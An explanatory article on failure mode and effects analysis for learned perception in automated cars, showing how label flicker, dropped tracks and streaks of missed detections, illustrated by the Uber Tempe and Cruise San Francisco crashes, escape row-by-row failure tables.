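# Failures over time in learned perception, and why failure tables miss them

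## Failure tables, perception pipelines and feedback

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component of a system can fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. They record these in a worksheet, or failure table, with one row per failure mode. The car industry has long used FMEA for mechanical and electrical parts, and researchers now also apply it to perception software, which turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of the objects around a vehicle. Developers build much of this software with machine learning, training a program on labelled examples of pedestrians instead of writing rules for recognising them. The program runs many times a second, and the car's behaviour depends on the whole sequence of outputs. Missing a pedestrian in one output may make no difference, but missing the same pedestrian in twenty consecutive outputs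 may lead to a collision. How well a failure table can represent such sequences depends on how engineers fill it in and on what the rest of the car does with each output.

### How engineers fill in a failure table

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *FMEA/FMECA* traces the method to a United States military procedure of November 1949. NASA used it during the Apollo programme, and the car industry adopted it later. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out the steps in detail but excluded software. The current international standard, the IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), applies to hardware, software and human processes.

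An analyst chooses a component, writes down its function, and then lists its failure modes, which are the observable ways it could fail to perform that function. To guard against gaps, the Department of Defense requires analysts to check every output against a list of typical conditions: premature operation, failure to operate at the prescribed time, intermittent operation, failure to stop at the prescribed time, loss of output, and degraded output. For each mode, the analyst records the probable causes and traces the effects upwards from the component itself (the local effect) to the assembly around it (the next higher effect) and the whole system (the end effect).

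Then come the ratings. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Failure Mode, Effects Analysis* (2005) gives scales suited to the car industry, each running from 1 to 10:

- Severity (S) rates the most serious effect. A 1 means no discernible effect, and a 10 means that the failure endangers safe operation without warning.
- Occurrence (O) rates how often the cause will produce the failure. A 1 stands for fewer than 10 failures per million items, a 4 for about 1,000, and a 10 for 100,000 or more.
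- Detection (D) rates the chance that checks on the design will find the problem before release. Here a low number is good: 1 means almost certain discovery and 10 means none.

The product of the three is the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number lies between 1 and 1,000. The team first gives special attention to any row with a severity of 9 or 10, then uses the number to decide which rows to work on. Each recommended action gets a responsible person and a date, and the team rates the row again once the action is complete.

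Multiplying the three ratings can rank a rare but deadly failure (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) below a frequent rattle that is hard to find in testing (3 × 5 × 5 = 75). The American and German car industries' joint handbook of 2019 dropped the resulting number. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains that analysts instead use the three ratings to look up an "action priority". AIAG (2019), the American partner in that handbook, also announced a supplementary form of FMEA for monitoring and system response. The older number is still common and is easier to follow in an example.

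For example, one row in the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance covers the blockage of a sea chest, the opening through which a ship takes in ballast water. The blockage stops the tanks from filling, so the ship loses stability and its hull stresses rise. Valve position indicators and tank level gauges reveal the problem. The crew can clear the chest with steam, and the ship has three other sea chests. The analysts rate the outcome as "degraded", one step below critical.

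Analysts normally fill in each row as if nothing else were wrong. The Department of Defense tells them to treat each item failure as "the only failure in the system" while they trace its effects, and PTC's *Limitations of FMEAs*, a software vendor's documentation page, describes the practice as assuming that all other items perform as designed. This keeps the table manageable, because a system with 1,000 failure modes needs only 1,000 rows, while covering every pair would take another 499,500. One exception is a failure that cannot be detected, for which the Department of Defense requires the analyst to add a second failure and check whether the two together are catastrophic or critical. Another is the failure of a back-up part, for which the analyst must include the conditions that made the back-up necessary. Even so, *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa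 and Topcu, 2025) describes traditional FMEA as focused on individual component failures.

### From one camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps onto the road 40 metres ahead. The car's camera delivers ten frames (sensor readings) a second, so the car moves 1.5 metres between frames. In a common design, each frame sets off a chain of five programs.

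The detector, usually a neural network, comes first. It turns the pixels into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Boxes that score below a threshold are discarded. A basic detector processes each frame on its own, while some designs take in several recent frames at once.

The tracker links these boxes over time. It stores a track for each object, which is a history of the object's position, speed and identity, and tries to match the boxes in each new frame to the existing tracks. A box that fits no track may start a new one, and the tracker deletes a track that goes unmatched for long enough. The tracker needs this history because one camera frame shows where a pedestrian is, but estimating how fast she is walking generally takes at least two.

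The predictor uses the tracks to forecast where each object will be over the next few seconds. It therefore depends on earlier frames, whether it stores them itself or gets their information through the tracks. The forecast also depends on the object's class, because a pedestrian is more likely to move than a parked bicycle. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that a wrong class can lead to a wrong predicted position, as happened before the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona.

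The planner selects a manoeuvre and a path, such as "brake and stay in lane". Many planners start from their previous plan and keep changes small where possible, while others plan from scratch each cycle. Finally, the controller converts the path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. It often adds up past deviations from the path to correct a steady drift, and this running sum is also a small memory.

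Perception gives the rest of the system a picture of the surroundings, which Molloy and McDermid call a "world model". The decision-making part has to treat this model as true because it has no other source to check it against. A planner with no defects can therefore produce a dangerous manoeuvre if the model is missing a pedestrian. The model is also always somewhat out of date, because sensing and processing both take time.

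### A sample row for a pedestrian detector

The row below treats the detector as an ordinary component. Each column of the worksheet is shown as a separate line. The ratings are invented for illustration but follow the Bureau of Indian Standards' scales. Two of the causes appear in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system. The system's developers expected trouble with partly hidden people, and they traced missed children mainly to the few pixels available at long distance.

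| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Camera-based pedestrian detector |
| Function | Report every pedestrian on or near the road within 80 metres |
| Failure mode | Pedestrian not detected |
| Operating mode | Automated driving in a city, by day |
| Causes | Another object hides part of the person; few pixels at long distance; too few similar people in the training images |
| Local effect | The detector's output has no box for the pedestrian |
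| Next higher effect | The tracker receives no position for the pedestrian, and the planner treats the lane as free |
| End effect | The car does not brake and may hit the pedestrian |
| Severity (S) | 10 |
| Occurrence (O) | 8 (about 20,000 misses per million frames that show a pedestrian) |
| Current design controls | Prevention: rules for collecting varied training images. Detection: a test on labelled images before release |
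| Detection (D) | 4 (moderately high chance that the test reveals the problem) |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 8 × 4 = 320 |
| Warning in operation | None; the output is the same as for an empty road |
| Compensating provision | Comparison with radar data |
| Recommended action | Add training images of distant and partly hidden pedestrians, then retrain |
| Responsibility and date | Perception team, before the next software release |
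| Action taken | Retraining on the enlarged set |
| Revised ratings | S 10, O 6, D 4; risk priority number 240 |

The table's occurrence scale counts failures per million items, which suits factory parts. A detector is a single program that runs repeatedly, so the analyst has to choose what to count. Frames are the obvious choice because a test on labelled images already gives a miss rate per frame. Severity stays at 10 after retraining because a collision would be just as bad. The detection rating concerns tests before release, while the warning entry concerns what a driver or a monitoring program could notice on the road.

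Published analyses contain similar rows. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), for example, has one for a 60 km/h speed limit read as 120.

### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

The worksheet uses "failure" for everything that can go wrong, but safety engineers use several terms. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) builds on a standard chain from dependability research in which a fault leads to an error and the error leads to a failure. A fault is a defect, such as a damaged memory cell or a coding mistake. An error is an incorrect value or state. A failure occurs when a component or system stops delivering its function. Which term applies depends on where one draws the system boundary. A missed pedestrian is a failure of the detector, but only an error within the car, since later processing may still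 compensate for it. Perception researchers mostly call wrong detector outputs errors and reserve "failure" for the unsafe action of the larger system.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that does not brake when someone is in its path. Engineers judge its risk by how likely it is and how severe the harm would be. Car engineers also consider whether the people involved could still control the situation.

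With learned perception, a chain of failures can begin without any defect in the usual sense. The hardware works and the code does what its developers intended, but the detector can still miss a pedestrian. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several reasons. The training data may have gaps, and people make mistakes when they label the images. Learning methods tend to do better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A program may also rely on an accidental pattern, as one did when it used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. The report concludes that such perception systems will never be perfect and that designers must plan for this.

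This kind of weakness is called a functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing is broken. It may have no effect until a triggering condition exposes it. For example, a detector trained on too few pictures of people with umbrellas may work well in dry weather but miss people carrying umbrellas when it rains.

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions of a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, whether caused by random hardware faults or by systematic mistakes in hardware and software. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm from functional insufficiencies and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The missed pedestrian would fall under ISO 26262 if the cause were a damaged memory chip, and under ISO 21448 if it were sparse training data.

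### Open-loop tests and closed loops

Once the car is moving, its actions affect the next frame. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change its later inputs. An open-loop test runs the software on recorded data, which the software's outputs cannot change. The sample row's miss rate comes from an open-loop test.

Suppose the car in the earlier example has a human driver, and the trip is recorded. When the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, the driver immediately brakes at a steady 3.75 metres per second squared. The car stops after four seconds and 30 metres, 10 metres short of the pedestrian. Developers later replay the 40 frames of this stop to a new detector, which misses the pedestrian in the first ten frames and finds her in the other 30. The recorded car still slows to 11.25 metres per second during the missed second, because the driver had already braked. The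 test result is ten misses in 40 frames and a request to brake that came one second late.

If the same software is driving, the car doesn't brake during that second. It is then 25 metres from the pedestrian and still moving at 15 metres per second. To stop with the same 10-metre gap, it must now brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, twice as hard as the driver did, and harder still if the brakes respond with a delay. The frames also differ from the recorded ones from then on, because the pedestrian is nearer and hard braking dips the car's nose, which shifts the image. A nearer pedestrian fills more pixels, though, and may be easier to detect.

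Open-loop tests remain popular because they use real images, cost little, and give every version of the software exactly the same input. A closed-loop test needs a simulator, a test track or a public road, and two versions of the software may soon face different scenes because they drove differently.

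## Two crashes in which the car lost track of a pedestrian

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software had repeatedly changed how it classified her. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Both cars had detected the pedestrian well before the impact, and investigators found no broken component in either.

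### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the car's software, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the accident as a whole.

The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own driving software, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. Shortly before 10 p.m. it was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h, or 20 metres per second). A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. To reach the car's lane, she had to cross the beginnings of two left-turn lanes and then one through lane.

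The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It also kept a track of each object, and used this track and a goal that depended on the label to predict where the object would go next. For instance, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane.

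When the label changed, however, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It predicted the object's path as if it had only just appeared, and the result depended on the new label:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane could receive the goal of continuing along that lane.
- An "other" object had no goal. The software treated it as static, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
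- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from her measured speed if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the recorded data. Times are in seconds before impact.

| Time | Label | Earlier positions used? | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None yet | None; outside the car's path |
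| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | No, treated as a new object | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | No, label changed | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Yes | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | No after each change; yes while the label held | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | No, label changed | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Yes | Along the left lane |
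| 1.5 | Other | No, label changed | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | No, label changed | Along the car's own lane |

The label "pedestrian" never appears. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds the output flickered, changing repeatedly although the object had not. Even earlier, at 5.6 seconds, the radar had estimated the woman's speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed.

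A rough calculation from the lane widths suggests that the discarded positions could have been used to predict when the woman would enter the car's lane. At 5.6 seconds she was about 10 feet from the edge of the median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, roughly 10 feet further on, so she was walking at about 1.75 metres per second. At that pace she would cross the lane, which was 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, in about 2.4 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the car arrived. The data show her partly in the car's lane at that time.

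Extending a straight line through her earlier positions would therefore have predicted a collision almost four seconds in advance, if the sensors had measured those positions accurately. The car was then 243 feet (74 metres) away, and could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary.

Flicker explains only part of the error. The "bicycle" label held for about a second from 2.6 seconds onwards, and in that time the woman moved about 1.75 metres sideways. The software had this new movement history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the wrong label seems to have outweighed her actual movement. A steady "other" label would have been no better, because the software would have kept predicting that she was standing still.

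The NTSB gives three joint reasons for the wrong prediction: the software did not identify her as a pedestrian, dropped her tracking history when the label changed, and could not assign a goal to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Correcting any one of these might have helped, but a stable label could have helped only if it was correct.

### From a steering plan to "action suppression"

At 1.5 seconds the planner responded for the first time to the woman, who was partly in the car's lane and predicted to stay still. It planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the manoeuvre was no longer possible. The car had slowed by a mile or two per hour, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

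The software now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit makes the brakes come on gradually. With these limits, a car travelling at a steady speed needs 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained.

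Even this gradual braking did not begin, because the emergency triggered what Uber called action suppression. For one second, the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Here the delay took up five-sixths of the time left before the crash.

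The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and in that case Uber's design did not allow full braking just to make the impact less severe. The software sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. Investigators could not determine whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

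A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its limits allowed, instead of suppressing its response, it would have hit her at perhaps 30 to 35 mph. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These speeds are still dangerous to a pedestrian, but the difference may matter for survival. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be reasonable in a developmental system, but it objected to combining this with a rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable. It found that the combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

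### Uber's changes and its re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and predicts its path from both the label and the full history.

Uber changed several other things at the same time. The software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, and the car now braked in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the speed of the impact. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and left Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking switched on while Uber's software was driving.

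At the NTSB's prompting, Uber then used the recorded sensor data to simulate the crash with its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version labelled the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. According to Uber, this would have prevented the crash.

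Recorded data are well suited to finding when braking would begin, because until then the simulated car has done nothing different from the real one. The result is much weaker evidence about the label-change rule, because it reflects all the changes in the September version, including some that the NTSB does not specify. That version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian early on, so it may hardly have needed the new rule. To measure the effect of the rule alone, Uber would have had to add it to the old software, keep the old labels, and change nothing else. The published result also comes from Uber, whose car was in the crash.

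The removal of action suppression has had a similarly limited test. Uber reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At the time of the crash, Uber was testing at up to 45 mph.

### The probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, rather than the software. It attributed that failure to her phone, which was streaming a television show and had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

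The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The agency attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing.

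Uber's management had removed safeguards that might have made up for a bad prediction. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

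The changing labels and the lost history therefore explain much of why the software reacted so late, but not why nobody was watching the road or why the car had no working backup. Uber also had good reason to expect pedestrians in the road. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

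The public record of the Cruise crash is less detailed. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, does not cover vehicle safety. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, but released that analysis with heavy redactions. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), Exponent is known for working with defendants.

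Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into one account in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He recommends assuming that both reports present events as favourably as possible to Cruise.

The Cruise car, with nobody on board, was waiting at a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Cruise car had been tracking her for over half a minute. It had accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived.

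By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. The software did not consider that possibility. The rest happened quickly:

- **2.9 seconds before impact:** The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without having braked. The Cruise car is beside it at 17.6 mph.
- **2.0 seconds:** The Cruise car's software drops her track. It then classifies and tracks her only intermittently.
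- **0.78 seconds:** She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. The car is travelling at 18.4 mph.
- **0.41 seconds:** A collision-checking program predicts an imminent collision.
- **0.3 seconds:** The software correctly labels her as a pedestrian for the last time.
- **0.25 seconds:** It sends steering and braking commands. The car has reached 19.1 mph.
- **Impact:** The car hits her at 18.6 mph.

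According to the Exponent analysis that Koopman cites, the car would have avoided her completely if it had started braking at 0.78 seconds, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The software sent its first braking command about half a second later, when the car had already covered about 4.5 of the 6.6 metres. It finally braked because it had registered occupied space directly ahead and assumed that this might be a person, not because of a pedestrian track.

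Cruise, however, wrote in its announcement of the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her", and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the car as braking "aggressively" but still making contact. The timings do not support this account, because the car slowed by only about half a mile per hour before impact and braked at more than half of one g only afterwards. "Unavoidably" may be fair by the standard of a human driver, who according to Exponent could not have reacted in time, but a computer could have reacted soon enough.

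It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the lost track. In Tempe, a known rule connected each label change to a wrong prediction, whereas Koopman's timeline contains only the loss of the track and the late response. A continuous track might have let the planner brake as soon as the woman entered the lane. To brake earlier, the software would also have had to predict that a person struck in the next lane could end up in front of the car. Exponent listed the failure to predict this as a contributing factor.

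### The wrong diagnosis and the pullover

Cruise's software included a Collision Detection Subsystem, which identified the type of impact after a collision. Depending on the type, the car either stayed where it was or pulled over to get out of traffic. The subsystem relied partly on tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's own body largely hid the woman from its lidar sensors.

The program classified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. A map error contributed, since the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

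The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, with the woman underneath it. It set off again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of impact, but the car was already moving again. The woman's legs caused a wheel to slip, and the car made its final stop at 8.8 seconds, after the software detected the slip. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

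A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision, but did not classify or track them. Koopman argues that the car had enough recent information to infer that it might have hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. In his view, it should not have moved again without permission from the remote staff.

Cruise filed a recall on 2 November 2023 for all 950 units of its driverless software. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The remedy was an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem. Cruise said that with this update, the car would have remained stationary after the impact. The recall did not address the dropped track or the late braking.

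The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed the investigation in January 2025 because the recall dealt with the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise no longer had any driverless cars on public roads (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

### Searching for failures when no component is broken

In Tempe, the investigators found no defect in the Volvo's brakes, lights or other major mechanical systems. Uber had calibrated the sensors five days earlier, and its software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The lack of reported failures is weaker evidence than a physical inspection, since software can report only failures it can detect. In San Francisco, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as ordinary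 defects.

Cruise's recall filing put the share of affected cars at 100 percent. The problem was in the design that every car shared, so comparing the crashed car with another one would not have revealed it. The filing does use the word "defect", and software that drives off with a person under the car can reasonably be called defective.

This makes FMEA harder, because it starts from component failures. The earlier sample row, "pedestrian not detected", doesn't describe Tempe, because Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash and the software tracked an object until impact. A row for "pedestrian given the wrong label" comes closer. An analyst who traced the effects of the wrong label into the path prediction, and knew what happened to the track after a label change, could have found the danger.

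The analyst would probably not have added a row for the path prediction dropping the track, because Uber's developers had designed it to do that. The analyst would also have had to think of a label that keeps changing, which has different effects from a label that is wrong once. The US Department of Defense's old checklist might have helped, because it includes intermittent operation. Even then, the worksheet might not have room to record how often the label changes, and for how long.

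In a failure table, a row for "pedestrian track lost" would naturally end with the car hitting the pedestrian. That effect already has the highest severity rating, so the analyst has little reason to look further. But in the Cruise crash, the software used tracking data again after the impact to decide whether the car should stay put. An analyst would have had to trace the effects of the lost track past the collision to find that the car might drive on.

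## Streaks of missed detections and what a tracker does with them

In Tempe, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions because her label changed. A more common way to lose a track is a miss streak, in which the detector fails to report the same object in several consecutive frames. Every detector misses objects in some frames, so every tracker has rules for handling misses. These rules work well when misses are brief and scattered, but much less well when they are clustered.

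### How a tracker starts, keeps and deletes a track

Most trackers repeat the same cycle for each frame. They first predict where each known object should now be, usually with a Kalman filter, which also stores how uncertain each track's estimated position and speed are. Suppose a pedestrian was 2.00 metres from the kerb in the last frame and is walking away from it at 1.5 metres per second. At ten frames a second, the filter predicts she is now 2.15 metres away. It also raises the uncertainty a little, because she may have sped up or turned.

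The tracker then pairs the predicted boxes with the detector's new ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. A common measure of mismatch is how little two boxes overlap. If the pedestrian's track gets a box, the filter corrects its estimate:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

In this simple case, the gain is between 0 and 1, and it rises as the prediction becomes more uncertain relative to the measurement. If the detector puts the pedestrian at 2.25 metres and the gain is 0.4, the new estimate is 2.19 metres, and the uncertainty falls. If her track gets no box, the filter has no measurement to correct the prediction with. The tracker keeps the prediction as its estimate, which engineers call coasting, and the uncertainty grows with every frame.

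An unmatched box could be a false alarm, so the track it starts is tentative at first. The tracker usually confirms the track and passes it on to the planner only after several hits, often three. A confirmed track can coast through misses, but the tracker deletes it after a set number in a row. Any hit before that resets the count.

The number of consecutive misses before a tracker loses an object varies a lot between systems. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and another five lead to a crash.

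A high limit also causes errors, because the tracker may go on reporting a pedestrian who has left, or report her in the wrong place. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 dashcam clips, using a program that saves energy by running the detector on only some of the frames. When the detector runs but returns no box for a confirmed object, the program fills in the predicted box, for at most two such frames in a row. This raised average precision, a standard detection score between 0 and 1, from 0.577 to 0.617. In pilot tests, limits of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output. The clips have about five labelled frames a second, so five frames last about a second, long enough for a pedestrian to change direction.

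### How deletion can lengthen a gap

Suppose a tracker deletes a track at the fifth miss in a row and confirms a new one at the third hit. If the detector misses the pedestrian for four frames, the planner still receives an unbroken track. If it misses her for five, the tracker deletes her track in the fifth frame. The detector finds her again in the sixth frame, but the tracker doesn't confirm a new track until the eighth, so the planner has no pedestrian in frames five, six and seven. At ten frames per second, one additional miss has created a gap of 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres.

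More generally, suppose the tracker deletes a track at the *K*th miss in a row and confirms one at the *M*th hit. A streak of *L* misses followed by steady detection then causes this gap in the tracker's output:

- no gap if *L* is less than *K*
- *L* − *K* + *M* frames if *L* is *K* or more

When *M* is larger than *K*, the tracker's gap is longer than the detector's. For example, a tracker that deletes a track at the first miss and needs three hits to confirm one turns a single missed frame into a gap of three frames. Taherin and colleagues introduced their fill-in rule to prevent this kind of lengthening. When *K* is five and *M* is three, the tracker's gap is two frames shorter than the detector's, but the last two frames of the tracker's gap come after the detector has found the pedestrian again.

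The gap grows if the detector recovers unsteadily. Many trackers drop a tentative track at its first miss, so the three hits must be consecutive. If detections are independent from frame to frame, a detector that finds the pedestrian in 90 percent of frames needs, by calculation, an average of 3.7 frames to produce three hits in a row, and one that finds the pedestrian in 50 percent needs 14. The new track also starts without a history, as in Tempe.

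### The same miss rate with and without streaks

The following example is pure arithmetic, with no measured values. A detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames, and the tracker drops her after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses her in all of five given frames is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

Now suppose the misses come in streaks. The simplest model is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a hit or a miss. Let the chance of a miss after a miss be 0.8. A streak then lasts 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 frames on average. To keep the overall miss rate at 10 percent, the chance of a miss after a hit has to be about 0.022. The chance of missing all five frames is now

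0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.041

This is about 4,100 times higher, although a test that only counts missed frames would give both detectors the same result.

| | Independent misses | Streaks averaging five frames |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a miss after a miss | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of missing five given frames | 0.00001 | 0.041 |
| Chance of missing ten given frames | 0.0000000001 | 0.013 |
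| Average time between streaks of five or more, at ten frames a second | About 3 hours | About 12 seconds |

The last row unrealistically assumes that the pedestrian stays in view for three hours. Raising the tracker's limit from five misses to ten makes a run of misses long enough to drop the track 100,000 times less likely if misses are independent, but only about three times less likely if they come in streaks.

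Some trackers estimate the probability that each object exists, rather than counting misses, and build the independence assumption into that calculation. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a case from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The detector lost a car ahead for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. If the tracker had previously put the car's probability of existing at 0.999, and the detector misses real cars independently in 5 percent of frames, the three misses would lower this probability to 0.11. Motro and Ghosh then gave each object a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends to persist from one frame to the next. With the same long-run miss rate, the probability falls only to 0.875, so the tracker is more likely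 to link the next detection to the existing track.

However, the gains were small when Motro and Ghosh tested the idea on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles. The hidden property raised a common tracking score from 86.4 to 86.6 out of 100 with a strong detector, and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. They suggest that few unexpected misses remained with the strong detector, partly because their tracker already accounted for objects that block the view.

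Persistent false alarms made a bigger difference. In one scene, the detector repeatedly reported a vehicle at the side of the road where there seem to have been only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. Each report had about a 15 percent chance of being right, but a simplified calculation that treats four of them as independent evidence gives a 99.8 percent chance that the vehicle is real. When the tracker also tracked probable false objects, the weaker detector's score rose from 60.6 to 74.7.

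### Simulated drives with gaps in detection

The planner's reaction also affects whether a gap leads to a collision. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied this in an early set of closed-loop simulations. They connected Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to a driving simulator. They bypassed Apollo's perception programs and gave its planner the simulator's list of objects with errors added.

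In the main scenario, the car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The other vehicle drove at an average of 7, 10 or 15 metres per second. A two-state Markov chain determined when it disappeared from the list and came back. The researchers varied the share of time the vehicle was on the list from 0 to 100 percent, and raised the average time before a change to as much as 10 seconds. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

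The proportion of runs without a collision rose with the detection frequency up to about 75 percent and then stayed level. The longest gap in a run had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection frequency, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

A 75 percent detection rate cannot be assumed safe in general, because the figure comes from one version of one planner on a simple following task, with invented errors and gaps that could last many seconds. The two measures also overlap, since a vehicle that is missing more often tends to have longer gaps. The finding that the longest gap has the stronger effect probably transfers better to other settings, because a planner can act on slightly old information only for a limited time.

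In another test, which the researchers designed to reproduce the Tempe failure, a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The detector found her in every frame, but the software sometimes failed to link her to her earlier track and treated her as a new object. As the probability of this approached 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed, did not predict that she would cross, and did not brake.

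Frequent, short interruptions were therefore fairly harmless in the first scenario but dangerous in the second. The vehicle ahead was already in the car's path, so its position was enough to justify braking. The pedestrian had not yet reached the path, and predicting her arrival required an estimate of her speed. Limiting the length of gaps would not have caught the second problem, because the detector had no gaps.

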